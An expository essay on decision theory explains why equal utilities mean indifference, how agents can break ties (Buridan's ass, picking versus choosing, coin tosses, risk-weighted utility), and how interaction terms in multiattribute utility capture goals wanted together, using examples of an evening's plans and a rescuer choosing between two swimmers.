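# Equal scores and indifference: how a rational agent handles two goals it values equally

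## What it means for two options to have the same utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. One of its main tools is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome for the agent. If one outcome has a higher number than another, the agent prefers it, and if the numbers are equal, the agent is indifferent between them. Economists, philosophers and designers of artificial agents all use utility functions, largely because they can then compare options that differ in many respects and weigh how good a result would be against the chance of not getting it.

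The rule that equal scores imply indifference can seem wrong. Suppose Nora has one free evening. Her sister is in town only that night, and a pianist she has wanted to hear for years is giving a single concert. She can't do both. A friend asks her to score the two goals out of ten, and she gives each a ten. The friend, who knows some decision theory, tells her that equal scores make her indifferent, so she may as well toss a coin. Nora replies that she isn't indifferent, because she wants both. Whether either Nora or the theory is mistaken depends on exactly what she scored and how she arrived at the tens.

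### Outcomes, goals and options

An outcome is a complete description of everything the agent cares about in one way things could turn out. The description has to be complete because preferences between partly described options change with the circumstances. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on the economists' model of choice, illustrates this with a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer. Nobody can rank the two in general, because the ranking depends on the hour, the weather and the food. People can rank more specific options, such as coffee with cereal at seven in the morning and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Similarly, "Nora hears the concert" leaves out too much to be an outcome. "Nora hears the concert from a poor seat, misses her sister, and her sister is hurt" comes closer.

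A goal is a feature that many outcomes share. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) treats a goal as a division of all possible outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. In the paper's example, a hungry monkey has the goal of getting bananas. Outcomes in which it gets them differ in how long it took, how good the bananas are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way, so some outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than some without. The paper's definition of a goal allows for this by holding everything else fixed. A feature is a goal for an agent if the agent finds an outcome with the feature at least as good as the same outcome without it.

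The definition ranks only some of Nora's options. Her two goals allow four combinations. Other things equal, an evening with both her sister and the concert is at least as good as an evening with one of them, and an evening with one is at least as good as an evening with neither. The definition doesn't determine how an evening with only her sister compares with an evening with only the concert. Wellman and Doyle concluded more generally that a set of goals fixes only part of a ranking, and that anyone who wants a definite choice must also specify how strongly the agent prefers one competing goal to another and how the goals interact. When Nora says that she wants both, she is comparing having both with having one, so she may or may not be indifferent between the two evenings on which she has only one.

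An option is something the agent can choose to do now, and the menu is the set of options at one decision. Some options lead to a known outcome. Others lead to a lottery, which is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If the concert may sell out before Nora reaches the door, setting off for it is a lottery between hearing the pianist and being turned away.

### Why equal utility is indifference

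Decision theorists usually define strict preference and indifference in terms of one relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ⪰ y, when it considers x at least as good as y. If x ⪰ y holds and y ⪰ x does not, the agent strictly prefers x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between x and y, written x ~ y, which means only that it considers them equally good. A person can be indifferent in this sense between two outcomes and still long for each of them. Any improvement to one option ends the indifference. If Nora were indifferent between her two evenings and the concert hall then gave her a better seat, she would have to prefer the concert.

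A utility function u represents an agent's preferences when, for all x and y,

u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x ⪰ y.

Now suppose that u(x) = u(y).

1. Then u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(x).
2. So x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x, which is the definition of x ~ y.

The steps also work in reverse, so if an agent is indifferent between two options, the options have equal utility. This requires no further assumption about psychology, and an agent for whom two options have equal utility must be indifferent between them.

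An agent may, however, have no utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the theorem that a utility function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the agent's preferences over them are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the agent finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, it finds x at least as good as z. The function requires completeness because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so the condition above turns every pair of numbers into a preference or an indifference. An agent that cannot rank some pair of options therefore has no utility function over them, even if someone assigns them numbers.

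*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses an example to explain where utility numbers come from. Jill lists the alternatives on lined paper, putting the ones she prefers in higher rows and the ones she is indifferent between in the same row. She then numbers the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. Any such numbering is an ordinal utility function, which means that only the order of the numbers carries information. A top score therefore shows only that an alternative is in the top row, and it could be excellent or just the least bad option.

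Jill ranks her options first and assigns them numbers afterwards. She takes a banana over an apple because she prefers the banana, not because it has greater utility, since its utility only records where she ranked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares ordinal scales of this sort to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which topaz has a higher number than talc because topaz scratches talc and talc does not scratch topaz. If a geologist found that one of two minerals with the same number scratched the other, and not the reverse, she would correct the table. Likewise, if Nora prefers the evening with her sister, or cannot rank the two evenings, then giving them equal utilities describes her wrongly, and the description should be corrected. She has no duty to change her feelings to match it.

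Philosophers disagree about how much the numbers describe. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* sets out two views. Formalists hold that the ranking contains all the psychological facts and that utility merely redescribes it. Realists hold that the strength of a preference is a separate psychological fact, which the ranking may reveal. Wedgwood treats utility as a measure of how strongly an agent prefers one prospect to another. Equal utilities mean indifference on that reading too, so the disagreement doesn't change Nora's case.

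Watching Nora leave for the concert hall would not show whether she prefers the concert or is indifferent. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* point out that an indifferent agent may choose at random, so choosing x over y is compatible with either preferring x or being indifferent.

### Utility for lotteries

Ordinal utilities are too weak for decisions under risk because they represent only the order of an agent's preferences. Suppose one fair coin toss yields outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another yields outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first toss averages 3 and the second 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the agent's preferences over them are unchanged, but the second toss now has the higher average, 5. To compare lotteries by their averages, the sizes of the gaps between utilities must be meaningful.

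In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when they do. They imposed four axioms on an agent's preferences over lotteries, with sure outcomes as a special case:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it finds the first at least as good as the third.
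- Continuity: if y lies between x and z in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between x and z that the agent finds exactly as good as y.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, keeps their order.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L that gives outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, this is

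EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The entry *Decision Theory* uses three holidays to show how to measure u. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the lottery has expected utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the agent's preferences determine everything else.

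*Preferences and Utility*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, uses the best and worst outcomes as the fixed points of its utility scale. The utility of any outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. A top score means that the agent would not trade the outcome for any lottery in which the best outcome is less than certain. If Nora's outcomes include an evening with both her sister and the concert, and she prefers it to an evening with either alone, neither of those two evenings can have the top score.

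Each axiom has critics. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences would trade x for y, y for z, and then z plus some money for the x it started with. Continuity seems to fail for people who say that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, though the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The economist Maurice Allais published an example against independence in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, one of 100 tickets is drawn. The safe lottery pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky one pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose the safe one. But if the 66 tickets pay nothing in both lotteries, many people prefer the 33 chances of $2,500 to the 34 chances of $2,400. Independence rules out this pattern because the 66 tickets pay the same in both lotteries each time, yet the people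 who show it do not seem obviously irrational.

Completeness is the requirement most relevant to Nora's case. *Preferences and Utility* defends it by arguing that an agent has to act, and that in acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. This argument works if a preference is just a disposition to choose. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may have to choose before reaching any judgment. Many of them therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. A common weaker requirement is that the agent could fill in its missing preferences without violating transitivity or the other requirements.

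### Scores that are not utilities

A utility function is derived from an agent's preferences. People also assign numbers to goals and options in other ways, such as asking for ratings out of ten, counting money or estimating pleasure, and the two-line proof does not cover those numbers.

People can prefer one of two options even when their scores in dollars are equal. A certain million dollars and a fair coin toss for two million or nothing have the same expected payoff, but *Preferences and Utility* notes that most people strictly prefer the certain million. Defining "prefers" as "expects more money from" would make these people indifferent, but Wedgwood rejects this definition. Preferences in that sense would satisfy the axioms automatically, but they would lose their connection with rational choice. No rational agent could then pay more for an insurance policy than its expected payout,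 which would make the insurance business impossible. Similarly, Nora's friend cannot make her indifferent by calling equal marks "indifference".

Scores can also go wrong by leaving out something the agent cares about. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily hesitates between a red mug and a blue one and somewhat arbitrarily buys the red. Someone then offers her a pound to swap it for the blue, and she declines. Fixed scores for the mugs can't explain both her hesitation and her refusal, since she would have taken the pound if the scores were equal and wouldn't have hesitated if they weren't. Her behaviour makes sense once the outcomes include what happens to her possessions, because for Emily, giving up a mug she owns is different from never having bought it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" for a measure that includes every such motive, even unconscious ones.

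Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill would have found the friend's inference less natural, because they understood utility as pleasure or happiness. Two outcomes could contain equal amounts of pleasure, and an agent who also valued knowledge or loyalty could still prefer one of them. The modern definition makes utility a measure of preference itself, so an agent is indifferent between options with equal utility. Some scores nearly meet this definition, in particular one-way scores. A one-way score is always higher for an option the agent prefers, but the agent need not be indifferent between options with equal scores.

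### What Nora's tens could mean

Nora may value the two evenings equally, in which case her protest expresses how much she will miss whichever one she gives up. Or she may have scored her goals but not the outcomes. The tens then don't determine what either evening is worth to her, or what both would be worth together, which would include an interaction term for their joint value. A ten might also mean that she considers something priceless. If such values have no finite limit, ordinary sums and averages may no longer distinguish a better option from a worse one.

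She could also consider the evenings equally good and still strictly prefer to let a coin decide, although the expected utility formula gives the toss the same utility as either evening. Or she could have a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one evening nor is indifferent between them, so a slightly better seat at the concert would leave her as undecided as before. The difficulty may also be that she has options her friend didn't mention. Her sister may be free for breakfast, or the hall may have a second ticket.

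## A donkey between two identical bales: choosing when the tie is real

If Nora really values her two evenings equally, her tens are accurate and she is indifferent. Philosophers usually discuss this situation through a simpler case called Buridan's ass. A hungry donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay. It cares only about eating, so it has no reason to choose one bale over the other. In the story, it therefore stays where it is and starves.

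The equal score is correct here because the two bales would give the donkey the same thing. One extra handful of hay in the left bale would be enough to make the donkey choose it.

The puzzle is much older than its name. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle mentioned a man who is as hungry as he is thirsty and cannot move from his place between food and drink. He was mocking the idea that the Earth stays still because the forces on it are equal in every direction. The medieval Persian philosopher al-Ghazali made the puzzle about choice by imagining a man who wants two equally appealing dates and can take only one. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) quotes his conclusion that people must be able to differentiate between two similar things.

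Jean Buridan taught philosophy in fourteenth-century Paris. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the will can put off a choice when it is unclear how good an alternative is and the intellect judges further thought worthwhile. The donkey appears nowhere in his writings. Later critics probably invented it to parody the idea that a free will could show its freedom by doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Buridan* cite a logic text of 1597 that calls the animal Buridan's, about eighty years before Spinoza's *Ethics* did.

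### Why the donkey can eat

Suppose that going left and going right each have utility 1, and going to neither bale has utility 0. An agent that maximises utility takes an option x such that u(x) ≥ u(y) for every other option y. Only left and right meet this condition, so maximising utility permits either bale and rules out starving.

The conclusion that the donkey starves requires a stricter rule, under which an agent may take an option only if it has more reason to take that option than any other. In terms of utility, u(x) must be greater than u(y) for every other option y. Leibniz accepted something like this rule because he believed that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. He said that the donkey would starve if the case were possible, but he doubted that such perfect indifference ever occurs. However, the strict rule also rules out eating neither bale, since eating either one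 is better, so it permits none of the donkey's options.

Strickland, in *God's problem of multiple choice*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating starvation as a third option. One might object that starving is only what happens if the donkey fails to choose. Strickland replies that an animal can refuse food however many bales surround it, so starving is always an option. A donkey that rejected this option and then starved through indecision would be allowing the outcome it had rejected. The utility argument holds either way, because starving has utility 0 whether or not the donkey chooses it.

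Strickland contrasts the donkey with a robot that can measure distances very precisely and is programmed to approach haystacks. He expects the robot to stand still between two equidistant stacks because it follows only logic. But whether it stalls depends on its program. It will stall if it moves only towards a strictly nearer stack, but not if it moves towards any stack at least as near as the others.

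Doing nothing can also be the best option. In another of Strickland's examples, a gunman asks someone to choose between a shot through the left temple and one through the right, and will not fire until he gets an answer. The two shots have equal utility, but silence has more, so a maximiser stays silent.

### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced separate words for two kinds of selection. An agent chooses when its reasons favour one option over another, and picks when it takes one of several options without a reason for taking that one. The donkey has a reason to eat but no reason to prefer either bale, so it chooses to eat and picks which bale to eat from.

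Ullmann-Margalit later described an everyday case in which someone offers you a bowl of candies that look identical. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. Shoppers face the same situation when choosing from a supermarket shelf of identical soup cans.

Some philosophers deny that people ever pick, because they suppose that the options always differ in some way, even if the agent hasn't noticed. Champagne objects that a difference of a fraction of a gram between two soup cans plays no part in the decision of a shopper who doesn't know about it. If she asked for ever more precise weights, eventually they would match or she would stop caring, and she would face a tie. Other philosophers suggest that an unconscious influence determines which option the agent takes, such as sunlight falling on one of two bowls. Champagne thinks this turns picking back into choosing and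 prefers to accept a separate capacity to pick. A separate capacity seems unnecessary because, as Stone (2014) points out in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, all human behaviour has causes, but the causes are not always reasons. If sunlight causes the donkey to turn left without making the left bale any better, the donkey has still picked.

### Three ways to break a tie

An agent could break ties with a fixed rule such as "go left", with a random device such as a coin, or by taking whichever option it notices first. These methods are equally good for the donkey. If it goes left with probability p, its expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1, whatever p is.

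The philosopher Nicholas Rescher nevertheless argued, in a history of the problem, that random selection is the only reasonable method. His argument, as Strickland sets it out, uses al-Ghazali's dates. A man who takes neither date gets nothing. If he uses a procedure that favours one, he gets a date but has favoured it without a reason. If he selects at random, he gets a date and favours neither. Strickland agrees that the man should use a random device, but rejects Rescher's appeal to rewards because some ties, like the gunman's, offer none. He argues instead that an agent acts without reason if it simply wills one of two tied options, and avoids this by letting something outside its will decide. He borrows the term "auxiliary motive" from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who used it for the drawing of lots.

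Neither argument counts against a fixed rule. A donkey that always goes left when the bales are equally good need not believe that left is better. It has good reason to adopt some rule, since having one gets it fed, and "go left" works as well as any other.

Using a random device also requires choices. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, discusses an objection by the philosopher Eugene Chislenko. Anyone who tosses a coin must first select a coin and decide which side stands for which option. Tossing another coin to make those choices would require the same choices again, and if some other method can make them, it could have settled the original tie. Choosing whatever comes first avoids this regress and takes almost no effort.

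Shao replies that tossing a coin reduces regret. In his example, he must pick one of two restaurants and has forgotten which one he liked. A meal at the right one is worth 10 and a meal at the wrong one 5, so each has an expected utility of 7.5. If he chooses the wrong one himself, he may blame himself, but if he tosses a coin, he can blame luck. The toss may therefore be the better option once he subtracts the expected regret. This could be true even if he is 51 per cent confident that restaurant A is the better one. A is then worth 7.55 before regret and the toss 7.5, so the toss is better if it lowers the expected regret by more than 0.05.

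Avoiding regret is a good reason for some people to toss coins, but it doesn't help the donkey, which cannot regret missing an identical bale. If regret is part of the outcome, tossing a coin was never tied with choosing either restaurant directly, so Shao has a reason to toss, as does anyone who tosses a coin to be fair.

Fixed rules have a different difficulty, because a donkey that goes left only when the bales are exactly tied must first decide whether they are. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that no mechanism can turn a continuously varying input, such as the donkey's position, into a yes-or-no decision within a guaranteed time. Digital circuits have the same problem and can hover between 0 and 1 when a voltage arrives at an intermediate level. Engineers can manage this because the probability that a circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. A real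 donkey could in principle also hesitate for a long time, but the cause would be the physics of its decision mechanism, not its indifference.

### Whether action can show indifference

Some economists deny that anyone can choose between options while indifferent. Murray Rothbard, of the Austrian school, which derives economics from the logic of purposeful action, held that every action shows a definite preference for what the agent does over what it gives up. On this view, a donkey that walks left shows that it prefers the left bale, and two available options never have equal utility.

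*Choice and Indifference* (2010), a critique of this view from within the Austrian school, recounts an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Austrian economists accept the law of diminishing marginal utility, by which each additional unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before. But to speak of units of a good, such as pounds of butter, they must treat one unit as interchangeable with another, and an owner who regards two pounds of butter as interchangeable is indifferent between them.

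Walter Block replied that a man with a hundred pounds of butter regards the pounds as interchangeable only until he sells one. The pound he gives up and the pounds he keeps then become different goods. *Choice and Indifference* objects that this makes the preference a result of the choice, when it was supposed to explain the choice. The butter has not changed, and every pound would still serve its owner equally well. Block conceded that if units of a good are interchangeable because they are equally serviceable, Austrians must give up the law or accept indifference.

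Hans-Hermann Hoppe accepted that an agent can act and still be indifferent, but he described the action differently. In his example, a mother who loves her two drowning sons equally can save only one. By saving Peter, Hoppe argued, she shows that she prefers one rescued child to none, but she has not chosen Peter over Paul. Likewise, the donkey has chosen a bale over no bale. This is close to the distinction between choosing and picking, and it seems right for some agents, but Hoppe needs it to be right in every tie. *Choice and Indifference* replies that an agent may well think of its options separately, and that on Hoppe's account the number of options an agent has would depend on its preferences.

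Like Nora's leaving for the concert hall, the donkey's walk to the left bale is consistent with either a preference for that bale or indifference. It rules out only a strict preference for the right bale or for starving. Rothbard was right that no single action can demonstrate indifference, because the donkey would have to choose each bale over the other at the same moment. But it doesn't follow that the agent had a preference.

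### When a coin toss is worse than either option

For an expected utility maximiser, tossing a coin between two tied options is always as good as taking either. The independence axiom guarantees this. If f and g are tied, replacing g with f in a half-and-half mixture of the two doesn't change how good the mixture is, and a half-and-half mixture of f and f is just f.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended risk-weighted expected utility, a theory without this axiom that lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), a function of the probability p of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

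In *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, Doody applies this theory to two bets on a horse with a one-in-four chance of winning. Bet f is on the horse to win, and bet g is on it to lose.

| | Horse wins (1/4) | Horse loses (3/4) | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet f | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.125 |
| Bet g | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.125 |
| Fair coin between f and g | 4 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 | 2.03125 |

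Bet f is worth 2 + (1/4)² × 2 = 2.125, and bet g is worth 1 + (3/4)² × 2 = 2.125. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives at least 1, with a 7/8 chance of at least 2, a 1/2 chance of at least 3 and a 1/8 chance of 4, so it is worth 1 + (7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)² = 2.03125. The agent is indifferent between the bets but must not toss the coin, because the toss is worth less than either bet. Greater risk doesn't obviously explain this, since all three gambles have the same variance, 0.75.

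The problem also affects other ways of picking if the agent cannot predict what it will pick. Doody imagines an agent, Reu, who values each dollar equally and is standing in front of two doors. The first door has three prizes behind it, and she may take one: bet f, bet g or $2.125 in cash. She is indifferent among them. The second door has $2.0625 behind it. If she thinks she is equally likely to pick any of the three prizes, the first door is a lottery that she values at only $2. She should then open the second door, although she prefers each of the three prizes to $2.0625.

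Reu could instead consider one prize at a time, and either take it or discard it. Discarding it would leave her to pick between the other two, and she values that pick at less than 2.125, so she takes whichever prize she considers first. But then the order determines what she should take, and if she doesn't know which order she will use, her pick is uncertain again. Doody concludes that the theory assigns no stable value to the first door and that philosophers should reject it, though he offers no replacement.

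Reu could avoid the trouble by deciding in advance to take bet f and sticking to the plan. Doody answers that if the theory's defenders let agents bind themselves to plans in general, its advice becomes almost the same as expected utility theory's. A narrower policy of settling only ties in advance might be enough here, because it never requires Reu to act against a later preference. She would have no reason to abandon her plan, though little reason to keep it.

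None of this affects the donkey. Both bales offer a guaranteed meal, so a coin toss between them is also a guaranteed meal, and Buchak's theory gives it the same value as either bale. Doody's result requires at least one of the tied options to be a real gamble.

### Near-ties

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it can be to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. If one bale is worth 1 and the other 0.99, the donkey can gain at most 0.01 by comparing them further, yet this comparison takes the longest. An obvious remedy is to spend time on a decision in proportion to what is at stake. But working out how much time to spend also takes time, so at some point the agent has to stop calculating and act.

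Fredkin's observation applies when the outcomes are nearly equal in value. Shao's restaurants are tied only in expectation, and one of them is better by 5. If he could find out which, he would be sure of a meal worth 10 instead of an expected 7.5, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.5 to find out before flipping a coin.

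## Two goals that are wanted together: scoring the joint outcome

The donkey wants only one meal, so it gives up nothing when it leaves the other bale behind. Nora has two goals and would give up one of them on either evening. Her protest makes sense if she is indifferent between those two outcomes but strongly prefers a third that achieves both goals.

Two swimmers, A and B, are in trouble at opposite ends of a bay, and a rescuer in a small boat may be able to save one or both of them. If she cares only about who survives, there are four outcomes: neither survives, only A does, only B does, or both do. *Separability*, a textbook chapter on how an agent's values combine, describes the same structure for someone who wants only to be rich and to be famous. Being rich is only a goal for this person, and the outcomes are the four combinations of rich or not and famous or not.

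The rescuer has no favourite, so she is indifferent between saving only A and saving only B. She also prefers saving both to saving either one, and saving either one to saving neither:

both ≻ only A ~ only B ≻ neither.

This ranking is complete and transitive, so she has a utility function, and it gives "only A" and "only B" the same number. If she has fuel for only one trip, those two outcomes tie and she should pick one, as the donkey should. The tie no longer matters if a second boat arrives and she can save both.

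Running short of fuel changes which outcomes the rescuer can achieve, but not how she ranks them. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, make this distinction with a delivery truck that should be at the depot by noon and should also be clean. If the only road is muddy and the depot has nowhere to wash a truck, perhaps no plan achieves both goals. The goals then conflict in practice, but a clean truck may still be worth just as much at the depot as anywhere else.

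### What the second rescue adds

Let "neither" have utility 0 and "both" utility 1, and let a be the utility of "only A" and b the utility of "only B". Also let x be 1 if A survives and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if B survives and 0 if not. Then

u(x, y) = ax + by + (1 − a − b)xy.

When only A survives, x = 1 and y = 0, so the formula gives a. When both survive, it gives a + b + (1 − a − b) = 1. The interaction term, (1 − a − b)xy, adds the difference between the value of saving both and the sum of the values of saving each alone.

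For two yes-or-no goals, the formula assumes only that the rescuer has a utility function and prefers achieving both goals to achieving neither. Goals with many levels, such as tons of cargo delivered, need a further assumption. Haddawy and Hanks give a general formula for two attributes, drawing on the theory in Raiffa and Keeney's (1975) *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. This general formula is the sum of a weighted score for each attribute and a weighted product of the two scores. It holds if the attributes are utility independent of each other, which means the agent's preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the level of the other.

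To see what the interaction term does, suppose the rescuer has two plans. The all-or-nothing plan has an even chance of saving both swimmers and an even chance of saving neither. The one-survivor plan has an even chance of saving only A and an even chance of saving only B. Each swimmer has an even chance of surviving under either plan, so the plans differ only in whether the swimmers live or die together. The all-or-nothing plan has expected utility 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5. The one-survivor plan has expected utility (a + b)/2, which equals a when a = b.

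| a = b | Interaction term | Added by the second rescue | All-or-nothing plan | One-survivor plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | All-or-nothing |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equally good |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | One-survivor |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | One-survivor |

At 0.3 the two rescues are complements, because each is worth more if the other also succeeds. The swimmers might be a couple, and the rescuer might believe that either would be miserable without the other. At 0.5 the rescues are independent, because saving one swimmer adds the same amount whatever happens to the other. At 0.8 they are substitutes. The swimmers might be the parents of a small child, so the first rescue saves a life and keeps the child from being orphaned, while the second only saves a life. At 1 either rescue is enough. The rescuer might only want a witness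 who can tell her where a ship sank, and not care whether the other swimmer drowns.

All four rescuers are indifferent between saving only A and saving only B, so we could not tell them apart by watching them choose between the two swimmers. They would behave differently if saving both were possible but risky. Suppose a rescuer can either save A for certain or attempt a manoeuvre that saves both with probability q and otherwise loses both. The manoeuvre has expected utility q, so she should attempt it if q is greater than a. When q is 0.6, rescuers with a = 0.3 or 0.5 should attempt it, and a rescuer with a = 0.8 should save A. A rescuer with a = 1 never has a reason to take the risk.

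### Preferring one of two to all or nothing

Scott Richard studied this kind of comparison in his 1975 paper *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*. He identified a type of risk aversion that arises only when a utility function has more than one attribute. Of the three forms he considered, including the additive form, only the one with a negative product term has it. The rescuer with a = 0.8 shows this aversion when she prefers the one-survivor plan.

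Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, explain correlation aversion using wealth and health. A person chooses between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of losing some wealth or losing some health, and the second gives an even chance of losing both or neither. Someone who always prefers the first is correlation averse, and someone who always prefers the second is correlation loving. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger credit Richard with bringing the concept into economics and trace it to a 1952 work by Bruno de Finetti.

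Neither attitude is irrational. Eeckhoudt and colleagues point out that a person may value money less when too ill to enjoy it, which makes money and health complements. Another may value money more when ill because it buys care and comfort, which makes money and health substitutes. They cite mixed evidence from the economists Viscusi and Evans, who analysed workplace injury data and found that an extra dollar was worth more to people in better health, but almost always found the reverse when they looked only at minor injuries.

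For smoothly varying quantities such as wealth, Eeckhoudt and colleagues prove that a person who maximises expected utility is correlation averse exactly when the cross derivative of the utility function is never positive. In other words, extra health never makes extra money more valuable. A swimmer's survival has no derivative, but a simple difference does the same work:

u(both) − u(only A) − u(only B) + u(neither) = 1 − a − b.

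This is the coefficient of the interaction term. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* extends Richard's results from well-behaved functions to almost arbitrary ones.

When a = b, the rescuer's utility depends only on how many swimmers survive. Her preference for the one-survivor plan is then ordinary risk aversion about that number, because the plan guarantees one survivor and the alternative yields two or none. Wealth and health have no common unit, so economists needed a separate concept for them.

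### When values add up

When a = 0.5, the interaction term is zero, so the rescuer can score each swimmer separately and add the scores. *Separability* calls such a value function additive and discusses when an agent's preferences allow one. One condition is weak separability, which means that the agent's preference between two outcomes that differ in one respect doesn't depend on the other respects. The rescuers with a = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 all meet this condition, since each wants A to survive whether or not B does.

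Strong separability extends the condition to outcomes that differ in several respects at once. Suppose a third swimmer, C, is A's young daughter. The rescuer might prefer saving B to saving A if C drowns, and saving A to saving B if C survives. She would still count every extra survivor as an improvement, so her preferences are weakly separable, but they are not strongly separable because her ranking of A and B depends on C. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over three or more attributes have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable, given a technical condition for very large sets of outcomes. For two attributes, the theorem needs a different condition.

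Debreu's theorem concerns the ranking of sure outcomes, which reveals little about the rescuer. She ranks the four outcomes in the same order whether a is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the additive scores 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 represent that order. If she never faced risk, those scores would predict all her choices among the four outcomes. But using them to decide on the manoeuvre would lead her to the wrong choice, because the value of a lottery depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. At a = 1, additive scores fail even without risk. They require B's survival to add the same amount whether or not A survives, but "only B" is better than "neither" while "both" is no better than "only A".

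Haddawy and Hanks illustrate additivity for lotteries with wealth and fame. An agent with additive utilities is indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of being poor and famous or rich and anonymous, and the second gives an even chance of being poor and anonymous or rich and famous. Such an agent needs to know only the probability of each good, not how likely the two are to occur together. Comparing the rescuer's two plans is the same test, and it detects the interaction that her ranking of sure outcomes does not reveal.

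### Asking for the numbers

A designer who wants a machine to act on the rescuer's behalf has to find a and b. The usual lottery question would work, with "both" as the best outcome and "neither" as the worst, but ratings out of ten would not. The rescuer compares saving A for certain with a gamble that saves either both or neither. The probability of saving both that makes the two options equally good is a, and the same question about B gives b. Haddawy and Hanks use this method to find the weights in their model.

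The designer can check the rescuer's answers against her preference between the two plans. The one-survivor plan is better exactly when (a + b)/2 is greater than 1/2, or a + b is greater than 1. If she answers 0.8 to both questions and then prefers the all-or-nothing plan, her answers don't fit any single utility function, and the designer should ask again.

The questions include the outcome of saving both, even if the rescuer has fuel for only one trip. Haddawy and Hanks warn that people may answer inaccurately when a lottery contains an outcome they regard as impossible, and suggest using different outcomes as reference points or assessing the utilities directly. But a designer who wants to know how much the rescuer would value a second boat has to include "both" in some question. Describing a day when two boats were available could make that outcome easier to imagine.

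Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, reports a real case with two attributes. The nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts had to balance running short of blood that doctors requested against letting stored blood pass its legal lifetime. She had no formal scientific training. Keeney confirmed that her preferences met the utility independence conditions and built a function that seemed to represent them reasonably well.

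### When either goal alone is already the best

Suppose Nora's friend moves to the beach and asks the rescuer to score her outcomes. The rescuer would contradict herself if she gave "only A" the highest utility but insisted that she would prefer to save both.

1. "Both" is one of the outcomes, so u(only A) ≥ u(both).
2. A utility function satisfies u(only A) ≥ u(both) if and only if only A ⪰ both.
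3. A strict preference for "both" would require that only A ⪰ both be false. So the rescuer does not strictly prefer "both".

The proof doesn't use probabilities, and it applies to both ordinal and von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. It also holds for infinite values, though they create other problems.

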